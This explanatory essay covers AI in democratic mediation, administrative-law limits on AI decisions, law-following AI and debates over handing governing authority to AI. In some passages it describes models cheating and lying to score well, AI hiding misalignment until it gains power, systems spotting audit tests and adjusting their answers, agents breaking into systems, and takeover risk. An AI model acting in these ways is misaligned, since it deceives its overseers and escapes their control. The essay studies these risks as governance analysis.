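Mediation among citizens is further along, at least in experiments. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, reports tests of the "Habermas Machine", a system that works with groups of about five people who never speak to each other directly. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

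Suppose a group is discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short opinion. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election with one vote per member. It repeats this to produce several winning statements, which the real participants then rank. They write criticisms of the group's favourite, the system drafts revised statements, and they rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revision. The round takes about 15 minutes.

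The election favours compromises. Suppose five people vote on three statements: lower the voting age now, lower it for local elections first, or keep it at 18. Two people rank them in that order, and two rank them in the reverse order. The fifth ranks local elections first, then lowering it now, then keeping it at 18. The local elections statement wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though it is only one person's first choice.

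### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for winning, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries of what people thought.

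The effect on division was modest. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, which rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this measure by 40 points, so the average effect was roughly one person changing sides in every five groups. People who only read each other's opinions didn't move closer together. But groups also converged when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

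The machine's statements didn't underweight minority views. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave it a weight of 29%. This rose to 36% in the statements revised after the criticisms. Participants preferred the revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and agreement rose by a similar amount. After discussion, support for reducing the prison population grew from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts, so it may produce a well-written statement of a false belief that the group shares.

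The same team ran these repeat tests in 2023 with British participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) links to the questions and data, which anyone can analyse. An independent trial in which a real council or parliament had to respond to the group's statement would be much more informative, because people may compromise more easily when nothing depends on the result.

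Later systems have tried to go beyond small groups. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save people's time, but they might never read the arguments that changed their representative's position.

### Objections to AI mediation

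Whoever runs a mediator could tamper with it, for example by instructing it to favour statements the government likes. Participants would see only the finished statements. They would have some protection if the operator published the model's instructions and let outside groups rerun the same opinions through an untouched copy. As with the inspection model, a fingerprint could confirm that nobody had changed the system after the tests.

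The system could have a hidden bias even if no one tampered with it, because it learned from what earlier participants approved of and could also have picked up political leanings from its original training data. In the assembly, groups tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions, which could mean either that discussion led them to similar conclusions or that the system nudged them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards one side also moved that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring, but a small effect could easily go undetected in a single assembly. The test also measured only which way a statement leaned, so it could miss a statement that seemed balanced but persuaded people by leaving out the best argument against it.

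An AI mediator that moved opinion by several points across a country would be powerful even if it were unbiased. Human mediators also change minds, but thousands of them would have different biases, while a single AI system would apply the same bias everywhere. Organisers could reduce this danger by using mediators from several developers and showing participants one another's original opinions beside the group statement.

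Unequal bargaining power is a problem if AI mediators move from discussion to negotiation. Tessler and colleagues suggest they could be used for contracts and diplomacy. A company might want to build a data centre next to a poor village that badly needs jobs. A system that predicts what each side will accept could learn that the villagers will settle for very little, and propose that. Giving each side an equal vote wouldn't help, because the villagers might prefer a bad deal to none. Human mediators face the same difficulty. The law can set minimum terms before the talks begin, and the village can have its own adviser, but the mediator can't give the village more bargaining power.

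When citizens write their views privately, nobody can dominate by talking loudly or interrupting, although people who write well may still have an advantage. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) considers the structured rounds of criticism a strength of the AI mediator, but notes that participants can't interact directly. They therefore lose the chance to question each other and build relationships.

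Several critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around producing a consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's point that choosing what to optimise, which data to use and how to combine rankings reflects a view of what deliberation is for. In the voting-age example, a different rule could have reported a split between two camps, which might have been more useful to a legislator than a compromise that was only one person's first choice.

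Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. In that case, officials must not treat endorsement as consent to a policy. In a third of cases, participants said their original opinion still expressed their view better than the final group statement did. A council that used such a system could publish the level of support and the main objections alongside each statement, then hold its own debate and vote.

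## Legal limits on delegating governing decisions to AI

An AI inspector or mediator can leave the final decision to people. But when an AI system decides a question itself, or drafts answers that officials nearly always accept, someone has to determine which questions it may decide, what procedure it must follow and who can reverse the result. American administrative law has dealt with a similar problem for more than a century, because Congress delegates many decisions to agencies with more expertise.

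Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes borrowing from that law. An agency knows more than the legislators who created it and the judges who review its work. It may also drift from its purpose, for instance because the industry it regulates has captured it. People overseeing a governing AI would face both problems, since it might know more than they do and pursue something they didn't intend. Legislators can't check every technical decision without losing the benefit of having experts, so the law limits agencies in other ways:

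- **A guiding principle.** Congress can't simply hand over power. It must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.
- **Matters that nobody may delegate.** Congress must be very explicit before an agency can settle a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might keep critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI for themselves, or closely instruct any AI that works on them.
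- **Reasons on a record.** An agency must consider all the evidence it has collected and give its true reasons, not plausible ones it thinks of later. Judges can check this even if they can't judge the science.
- **Public comment.** An agency must publish a proposed rule and respond to objections. The people affected often know things that the agency doesn't.

### A testing threshold proposed by AI

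Caputo gives the example of a company's risk managers, who must decide how capable a model has to be before it needs a comprehensive evaluation. He thinks an AI system could research and propose a threshold, while an accountable person might still accept or reject it. A government agency would test the analogy more fully, because people can challenge its decisions in court.

Suppose Congress requires an agency to find AI models that would greatly help unskilled people attack software. A full test costs $1.6 million per model, so the agency first gives each model a cheap screening test. The agency asks an AI system to propose the screening score at which full testing becomes mandatory. The numbers below are invented.

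Under the law, at most one dangerous model in 20 may go without full testing, and within this limit the agency should test as few harmless models as possible. The agency gives the AI system these instructions and forbids it to consider which company made a model. If the law had required only a "reasonable" threshold, the AI would have had to decide how much danger the public should accept.

The agency has results for 60 earlier models that took both tests. Full testing found that 20 were dangerous and 40 were not.

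| Threshold | Dangerous models that would escape full testing | Harmless models that would get a full test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 of 20 | 26 of 40 |
| 40% | 1 of 20 | 15 of 40 |
| 50% | 3 of 20 | 8 of 40 |

The AI proposes 40%. It explains that 50% would break the legal limit and that 30% would add 11 unnecessary tests, at a cost of $17.6 million.

**The comments.** The agency publishes the proposal, the evidence and the AI's reasons, and receives 3,000 comments, of which 2,600 are copies of one letter. In his 2026 article on administrative law, Caputo suggests counting such copies as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence. Another AI system groups the comments by issue. A hospital association objects that the screening test includes none of the old software that hospitals use. A statistician points out that one miss among 20 models is too little evidence, because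 the true miss rate could be above 20%. The AI drafts a reply to each objection, and staff check the replies.

**The human decision.** The agency's director reads the proposal, the evidence and the main objections. She agrees with the statistician and chooses 30% for one year. That choice is still uncertain, because finding no misses among 20 models would be consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 14%. So she orders full tests of more models and adds old hospital software to the next screening test. She writes her own reasons for departing from the AI's proposal.

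A developer sues because its model scored 35%, which requires full testing under the final threshold of 30% but wouldn't have under the proposed 40%. The court would examine whether the law allowed the new threshold, whether the evidence supported it and whether the agency had answered the serious objections, but it wouldn't choose a threshold itself. It would also ask whether the public could have anticipated the change. The public probably could have, because the proposal discussed both thresholds. If the agency had ignored the hospitals, the court could order it to reconsider but leave the threshold in force so that dangerous models didn't escape testing during the delay.

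### The dossier, the change trigger and deference to audit

Caputo's 2026 article relies less on explanations. It warns that an agency may convincingly explain an AI system's answer without showing that the system works properly. It therefore proposes three legal instruments that would let courts check how an agency tested and supervised its AI.

The "Model and System Dossier" is a file that an agency would add to the record whenever it adopted an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. It has nine main parts, and the agency would give more detail when more was at stake.

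| Part | What the agency would record about the threshold AI |
|---|---|
| Role | That it proposes and the director decides, and how often directors change its proposals |
| Data | Where the results for the 60 models came from, and what they leave out |
| Performance | How many dangerous models its proposals would have missed, and of which kinds |
| Stress tests | Whether misleading comments or false test results could push the threshold up |
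| Monitoring | What would show that the old data no longer fit new models |
| Explanations | What outsiders can reconstruct of its reasoning, and how reliable that is |
| Changes | Every update and the reason for it |
| Responsibility | Which official owns the system and who may alter it |
| Supplier | The agency's right to audit the system, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

In court, a challenger could argue that the agency had tested the system badly or ignored a known weakness. If the supplier objected that the details were trade secrets, the judge could let the challenger's experts read them in confidence. The last part of the dossier would be especially useful here, because a supplier that also built frontier models would benefit from a high threshold.

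The second instrument, the "material-model-change trigger", deals with updates. Suppose a separate AI system grades the screening tests, and an update makes it stricter, so that every model scores five points lower. The threshold for full testing is still 30%, but a model that would have scored 33% now scores 28% and avoids full testing. The update has in effect changed the rule without anyone voting on the change or announcing it.

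Under Caputo's proposal, the agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects, but only if the change was material. A court would decide this by asking whether the change substantially altered the results, the factors behind them, the effect on particular groups or the system's basic design. Larger changes would require more procedure. Caputo argues that an update like the one to the grader amends the rule in fact, so the ordinary legal procedure for amending rules should apply. The argument matters because in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court stopped judges from adding procedural requirements that the statute doesn't contain.

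Under the third instrument, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored its AI system, and had independent auditors verify this. A challenger could overcome the presumption by showing a specific flaw, for example that the grader underrates attacks written in an unusual programming language. General distrust of AI wouldn't be enough. The court would be more sceptical if the agency had skipped the audit.

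For the audits, Caputo suggests combining the agency's own audit unit with inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and adding a central review of the most important systems, perhaps in the White House budget office. Of these, only the GAO works for Congress. A president who wanted a favourable audit could pressure the others, and the court's presumption would then protect a bad system.

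The instruments could also make government slower, and Caputo himself blames accumulated procedure for much of its slowness. He replies that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems it covers. He calls this claim falsifiable. If audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, his proposal fails and the dossier only adds paperwork. The rapid rise in the cost of testing frontier models is a bad sign, though a tool that does one narrow job for an agency should be much cheaper to test.

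### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Caputo calls his 2025 analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't always fit AI governance. The duty to give true reasons is one difficulty, because an AI system's written account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that such systems make it harder to force the executive branch to justify its choices.

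Caputo replies that officials aren't transparent either, citing psychological research showing that people often can't say accurately what influenced their judgement. An agency can also test an AI's explanation by running the AI again with different evidence. It can't do this with a person, who would remember the first decision. For example, the threshold AI's stated reason for rejecting 50% was that three dangerous models would escape. An auditor could alter the data so that only one would escape, then run the system again. If it still rejected 50%, the stated reason was probably false or incomplete.

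This test is persuasive only if the AI doesn't recognise it and adjust its answer, and some frontier models can do both. Caputo hopes auditors will eventually be able to check a model's reasoning by examining its internals, but acknowledges that current techniques give only limited insight into large models.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Officials obey the law partly because they could go to prison, lose a lawsuit or lose their jobs. An agency can retrain an AI system or switch it off, but it can't count on that prospect to deter the system from breaking the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) therefore argues that the law should require AI agents to be law-abiding by design, at least when they do government work. The paper compares this to a speed bump, which slows drivers without anyone fining them.

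They contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which serve whoever instructs them and break the law when the likely benefit outweighs the risk of getting caught. If the director told the threshold AI to delete from the record the dangerous models that would escape at a 50% threshold, so that the threshold seemed to meet the legal limit, a law-following system would refuse, but a henchman might do it if nobody was likely to find out.

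The idea extends rules that already apply to people. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. Civil servants may also refuse unlawful orders, though the extent of that right is unclear. O'Keefe et al. imagine a president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a duty to refuse that order.

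*Law-Following AI* proposes giving AI systems legal duties without making them legal persons, which Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies as the proposal's central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. In practice, people would bear most of the burden. The paper suggests that anyone who wants to use an AI agent in a high-stakes setting such as government should first have to show that it follows the law. The core of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on injuring others matter most, and the agent wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly.

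An AI system must understand the law to follow it. On LegalBench, a 2023 test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, but the models tested recalled the right rule only 59% of the time. O'Keefe et al. don't claim that such models were good enough, but they expect more capable agents to be reliable. Many crimes also depend on intent, which may be impossible to establish in a machine. O'Keefe et al. suggest that the law could often apply based only on what the system did. For example, it could forbid an AI agent from making false statements to obtain someone's property, whatever the agent "intended".

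The hardest cases would still be constitutional crises, in which even refusing an order means taking a side. Soldiers may judge a disputed order differently, but the copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse.

### Approval by Congress

The ability to copy an AI system also makes its mistakes more serious. If 1,000 examiners each decide 1,000 benefit claims a year, a biased examiner can mishandle at most 1,000 of them. A single AI system doing all their work could make the same mistake in a million cases. Caputo points out that corrections spread in the same way. Overturning one examiner's decision does little to improve other decisions, but a court that orders an agency to repair an AI system improves every later decision. Whether copying helps or harms depends largely on how quickly people notice the mistake. Undoing the earlier decisions would still be difficult, because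 cancelling a million at once could overwhelm the agency.

Courts may act too late when the harm is irreversible or the victims don't know about it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous government uses of AI in advance. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate already confirms.

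The process would work as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home.
2. It bans AI from these fields by default but exempts narrow systems, as well as development and testing. Officials who deliberately break the ban, and suppliers who deliberately help them, face civil and criminal penalties.
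3. The executive branch builds and tests a system, then sends Congress a report on its design, safeguards, test results, users and permitted changes.
4. Congress negotiates conditions, such as an expiry date or regular reports, and approves that particular system by passing an ordinary law.

O'Keefe, who also worked on the law-following proposal, now stresses that a law-following AI can still exploit legal loopholes. He imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find thousands of unnoticed crimes. A government could use it against political opponents and ignore crimes by its allies. Each prosecution might be lawful on its own, and defendants rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out. Before approving the system, Congress could require it to search everyone's records by the same criteria and report whom it flagged.

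The AI that sets the testing threshold would probably need no such approval, because O'Keefe doesn't list that task as a candidate and would leave many agencies out entirely. That seems sensible, since a bad threshold is public and a court can correct it.

Critics can reasonably doubt that a divided Congress could judge complex AI systems or agree in time. A president can often use a new AI system unless Congress forbids it, but under this proposal he couldn't use one in a protected field until Congress allowed it. Gridlock would prevent abuses, but it would also deny investigators useful tools. If approval took a year, the system would be far behind the best models by the time it was used. O'Keefe would let Congress authorise some changes in advance, such as security repairs, but replacing the underlying model might need another vote.

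O'Keefe accepts these concerns but thinks that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight by Congress would almost certainly be disastrous. He notes that early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations. He also proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so that Congress needn't rely on the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is part of the executive branch it would be checking. The office wouldn't help much if the president's party controlled both houses and approved whatever he wanted. The ban would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

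### Choices that need a democratic mandate

Caputo sets a limit on delegating questions of value to AI. He distinguishes three kinds of administrative work. AI could help most with large numbers of similar cases, such as benefit claims, where officials apply fixed criteria. It could also help experts write technical rules by making complex evidence easier to understand. The third kind involves value judgments that science can't settle, such as how to weigh privacy against security, or drug safety against patients' access to new drugs. Here he wants AI only to clarify the choice, for example by showing who would gain and who would lose.

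A single decision can involve both technical work and value judgements. Finding the cutoff score at which a screening test misses one dangerous model in 20 is technical, but choosing one in 20 instead of one in 50 is a judgement about how much danger people should accept to save money and time. Caputo warns of "value laundering", in which officials hide such a judgement inside an AI system and present the result as neutral. He would require agencies to disclose settings such as this cutoff in the record and explain who chose them and why.

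Congress often leaves such choices open because it can't agree or didn't foresee them. An official then has to make them, with a weaker mandate than Congress but at least in public. The choice may also pass to a company. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) argues that depending on private AI moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, over which the public has no say.

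Public comment can't fully fix this, because an agency may read every objection and still reject the majority's view. Voters can elect a Congress that changes the one-in-20 limit if it is in a law, but if it exists only in a supplier's settings, they may never learn that anyone chose it.

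## Whether AI should ever hold governing authority

An agency can give AI a great deal of work within these legal limits while people still make the final decisions. After a handover, an AI system would make those decisions, and no person could overturn them. One of the most detailed proposals that includes a handover is "Plan A", a policy scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It puts the handover more than a decade away.

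ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」* describes a staged transfer of control to AI. In 2029 the US and China agree to stop developing new models. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. The consortium caps AI at the level of the best human experts until 2035, then extends the cap to 2039 while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic AI and to verify the result. From 2040 the consortium relaxes the cap, and people transfer control of infrastructure and the armed forces to AI if it has proved safe.

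### The case for handover

The argument for giving AI governing authority depends on three premises: AI will make better decisions than people, those who delegate to it will outcompete those who don't, and human control will become nominal anyway. If all three are true, people can't keep control for long, and it might be better to transfer it deliberately to a carefully chosen system than to lose it by accident.

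Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, defends a version of the first premise. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, while dealing fairly is hard in "a country of cousins". According to DESIblitz, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese thinks governments should adopt AI where it can outperform people by clear criteria, but warns against careless use.

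Daniel O'Connell of the AI testing company EquiStamp compares programming to chess. For a short period, people working with computers played better than either did alone, but then computers became so good that people could no longer compete. If governing went the same way, an official who overruled the AI would usually make the decision worse. However, unlike chess players, who agree on what counts as winning, citizens often disagree about what a government should achieve.

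An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" argues for the second premise. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that betting on AI has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success. He thinks organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

People who expect control to become nominal mostly mean it as a warning. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, says in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check the work of AI agents in time. Senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft signed a related paper in a personal capacity, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that people who withdraw from AI research may lose both the chance to notice problems and the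 expertise to fix them, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

### The case against

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that making better decisions wouldn't be enough to justify government by AI. Since ancient Greece, he writes, supporters of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions than democracy can make. He doubts the promise, but thinks people should refuse to give up legitimacy and self-determination even if it were true. NDTV Profit quotes him as saying that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Similarly, a stranger who could choose a better career for someone than she would choose herself still wouldn't be entitled to choose it for her.

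A defender of handover could reply that democracies already let unelected experts make important decisions. Central banks, for instance, set interest rates that voters can't overturn. But a legislature can change a central bank's mandate or abolish the bank. Voters could democratically approve a permanent handover to AI, but their children could never reverse it. Legitimacy is therefore a much stronger objection to a permanent handover than to one that people can revoke.

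It doesn't answer the second premise, because a legitimate government could still lose to a faster rival. The better answer is that roon's evidence is about using AI, not obeying it. A company that lets AI write its software may beat its competitors, but that doesn't mean it would do even better if AI chose its directors. Delegation can also slow a company down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

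A country that gave its army to a misaligned AI system wouldn't win the competition with its rivals, because the system would control the army. Rivals therefore share an interest in agreeing not to do this, but they may still fail to agree. InfoCom reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that the US would reject any "globalist" scheme for controlling AI.

Even someone who cares only about good decisions has reason to refuse a handover for now, because nobody can yet verify that a very capable system is aligned. Paul Christiano, the CAISSI adviser, made this case in three lectures in November. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and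 he thinks developers can't yet rely on any of the proposed remedies. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is one expert's judgement, and others would give very different numbers.

A long record of good decisions wouldn't settle the matter either, because a misaligned system seeking power would also decide well until it had power. The third premise makes this worse for supporters of handover, because if people can no longer follow what AI systems do, they can't tell whether those systems decide better.

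The last objection is that people may be unable to undo a handover. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country is worth 100 points a year to its people under human government, 120 under an aligned AI and 0 under a misaligned one. A permanent handover today would have a higher expected value than permanent human government if the AI were more than 83% likely to be aligned.

Suppose ten years of research would establish whether the AI is aligned. Waiting would lose at most 200 points out of 12,000, so handing over control today would be better only if the AI were more than 98% likely to be aligned. But if people could take back control after one bad year, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

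The example assumes that the country can safely wait and that the research will succeed. If a rival would conquer the country in the meantime, waiting would be much worse. This is why the second premise is so important to the case for an early handover. Without it, even someone who expects AI to eventually govern better should prefer to wait.

### The dispute of November 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X at the start of November that "people should always be in control of the future" and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. That is a stronger commitment than a general preference for human control because it implies that OpenAI would have to stop at some point, though it leaves open who would decide when.

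On 25 November Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak, Axios's unnamed sources said some employees associated with Amodei agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

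Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that turning governance over to AI was "a terrible idea". He pointed to several of his essays, including one that proposes using AI to help citizens find common ground while they continue to make the decisions.

After Anthropic announced a mathematical breakthrough, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to NDTV Profit.

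Axios's report and Amodei's reply can both be accurate, since Axios described the views of some employees and Amodei described his own. Outsiders can't easily check what the unnamed employees believe. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's public record, and the closest thing to an exception he could find was one slide in a 2023 company presentation.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the expectation of a handover was a "silent consensus" and extremely common in AI safety circles. He added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. An employee who predicts that people will lose control may, for example, be working to prevent it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who used to lead alignment at OpenAI, rejected the idea of a silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz.

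Commercial rivalry probably influenced the argument. The heads of the companies all say that people should govern, and they are all automating more of the work. Mowshowitz suspects that "top AI executives" in the Axios report largely meant OpenAI. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as Anthropic's do. OpenAI's public goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 supports him on that point.

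### Where tasks end and authority begins

Amodei opposes AI "running the world" but has mixed views on AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, and he accepts that some cases are hard. For example, Anthropic said in early November that it didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Autonomous weapons are another hard case, because few tasks carry more authority than choosing a military target. Amodei has written that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy, although Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its present models for them.

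People could also lose authority even if they hand over only tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and have weaker reasons to listen to them.

A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies instead of wages has less to lose if its citizens are poorly educated or angry, much as some oil states do now. Citizens could still vote, but AI could also produce much of the news they read, and the companies that own it would have more money to influence the law. Each change would make the others harder to resist. Unlike a coup, in which particular people seize power, this gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if every system were aligned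 with its owner.

There are reasons to doubt this prediction. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, and pensioners remain politically powerful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and a country where hardly anyone worked might treat its citizens differently. In Plan A, AI does about 85% of all work by 2035, and the US government pays each citizen around $1 million a year. Citizens would be very rich but would depend on a government that no longer needed their labour.

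The same thing could happen on a small scale inside a regulator. Suppose an agency decides whether developers may release new models. It first lets AI run the tests, then draft the assessments, and later negotiate safeguards with the developers' own AI systems. Each step saves time and leaves the director's legal power unchanged. After ten years she can still refuse a release, but only by overruling an assessment that nobody on her staff could redo. She has lost most of her practical ability to refuse, even though the agency handed over only tasks.

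Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats deference to AI as a matter of degree. People might defer to AI completely on some tasks, or in fields where they can't check its work, and keep doing other work themselves. Redwood expects partial deference to matter well before anyone defers to AI on everything.

Axios reported in April that an Anthropic co-founder expects a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI improve itself recursively, and calls that step "the ultimate risk". A single decision would at least give the public something to debate, but O'Connell doubts there will be one. He told Cybernews that "there's no single point" and that computers just write all the code in more and more places.

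Apollo Research, whose staff wrote *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, therefore wants the government to find out how far the process has gone. According to Mowshowitz, it warns about the risks of handoff and calls for reports on how much of the relevant work developers have automated. The researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft asked for similar transparency. The evidence now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the new transparency laws don't focus on automated AI research, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

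A useful report would have to measure more than the share of work AI does. Cao suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. Companies could also report how often people overturn an AI system's decisions, and whether staff could still do the work if the system were off for a week. If they couldn't, the company would have given up more authority than its organisation chart shows.

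### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz objects that developers who reject handover have no workable plan for avoiding it. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. In his view, most company leaders know the public doesn't want a handover, so they talk about democratic control and hope to work out the details later with help from AI.

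Much of the instability comes from competitive pressure. If ten companies keep people in charge of every important decision and an eleventh moves faster by not doing so, the ten must stop it, copy it or fall behind. Altman has said that preventing a gradual handover would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today.

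Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes using AI to keep people in control. In Mowshowitz's summary, aligned AI systems would monitor the others and stay ahead of misaligned ones, so that none of those became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail at the current pace of AI progress, because people would quickly lose control. The proposal would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but takes this gap as confirmation that there is no plan.

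Leike puts more emphasis on alignment. In January 2025 he wrote that "we should actually solve alignment instead of just trying to control misaligned AI" (quoted in Buteau, *Lessons from Jan Leike*). Solving alignment would remove the strongest practical objection to giving AI governing authority, but not the pressure to do so. If an aligned system governed better than people, a government that kept the final decision would still have to explain why it accepted worse results. It would need to convince voters of Amodei's argument about legitimacy.

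Plan A tries to provide the missing cap through a joint US-China regulatory system. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) presents it as a minimum standard that other plans should have to beat, though Alexander wrote some of the plan's text himself. An agreement between the two leading countries would relieve much of the competitive pressure if each could verify the other's compliance. But Plan A assumes that the US makes only good choices. It also ends in a conditional handover, so it answers the claim that nobody has a plan but not the narrower claim that nobody has a plan for avoiding handover.

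The option Mowshowitz accepts, not building superintelligent AI, isn't obviously more stable. It would also need an agreement that countries could verify, and the temptation to break it would last as long as the ban. A cap has the same problem, though it would let people use existing AI while they waited. Christiano wants developers to slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they need to. Slowing down would give people more time to decide whether they should ever hand over authority.

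### Albania's AI minister

Albania is the only country that claims to have an AI minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet, responsible for removing corruption from public procurement. In parliament, opposition members shouted and banged their fists, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

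Diella's legal position is much weaker than its title suggests. Tirana Times reported that the presidential decree appointing Rama prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella. A person therefore answers for whatever the system does. Even so, legal experts have questioned how an AI minister fits into Albania's constitution.

Rama first promised that responsibility for awarding public contracts would move step by step from the ministries to the AI platform, according to Firstpost. He later described a more modest role in a speech published by the Albanian Government, saying that a large part of the procurement process no longer involved people, but that "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission", using information from Diella. He also promised that anyone could audit each step.

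Diella is a tool by this description, though potentially an influential one. If it collects all the evidence on the bids, the commission can't easily notice if Diella leaves out one of a bidder's strengths. It is unclear how much of this already happens. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026 IntelliNews reported that the government still hadn't fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

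The evidence that Diella has helped is also hard to interpret. According to Charter 97, experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations concluded in December 2025 that it had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although Albania's overall compliance with EU standards remained "problematic". But Albania had moved purchasing from ministries to a central body and trained its staff, and Rama himself credits these reforms with much of the progress. To separate Diella's effect from that of the reforms, researchers would need to compare similar tenders with and without it.

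Since Diella's appointment, two legal cases have drawn more attention than any of its decisions. In one, the actress Anila Bisha is seeking €1 million. She had agreed to let the government use her likeness for the chatbot, but says she never agreed to its use for a minister. In early 2026, a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed, according to Ta Nea. The government denies misusing her image.

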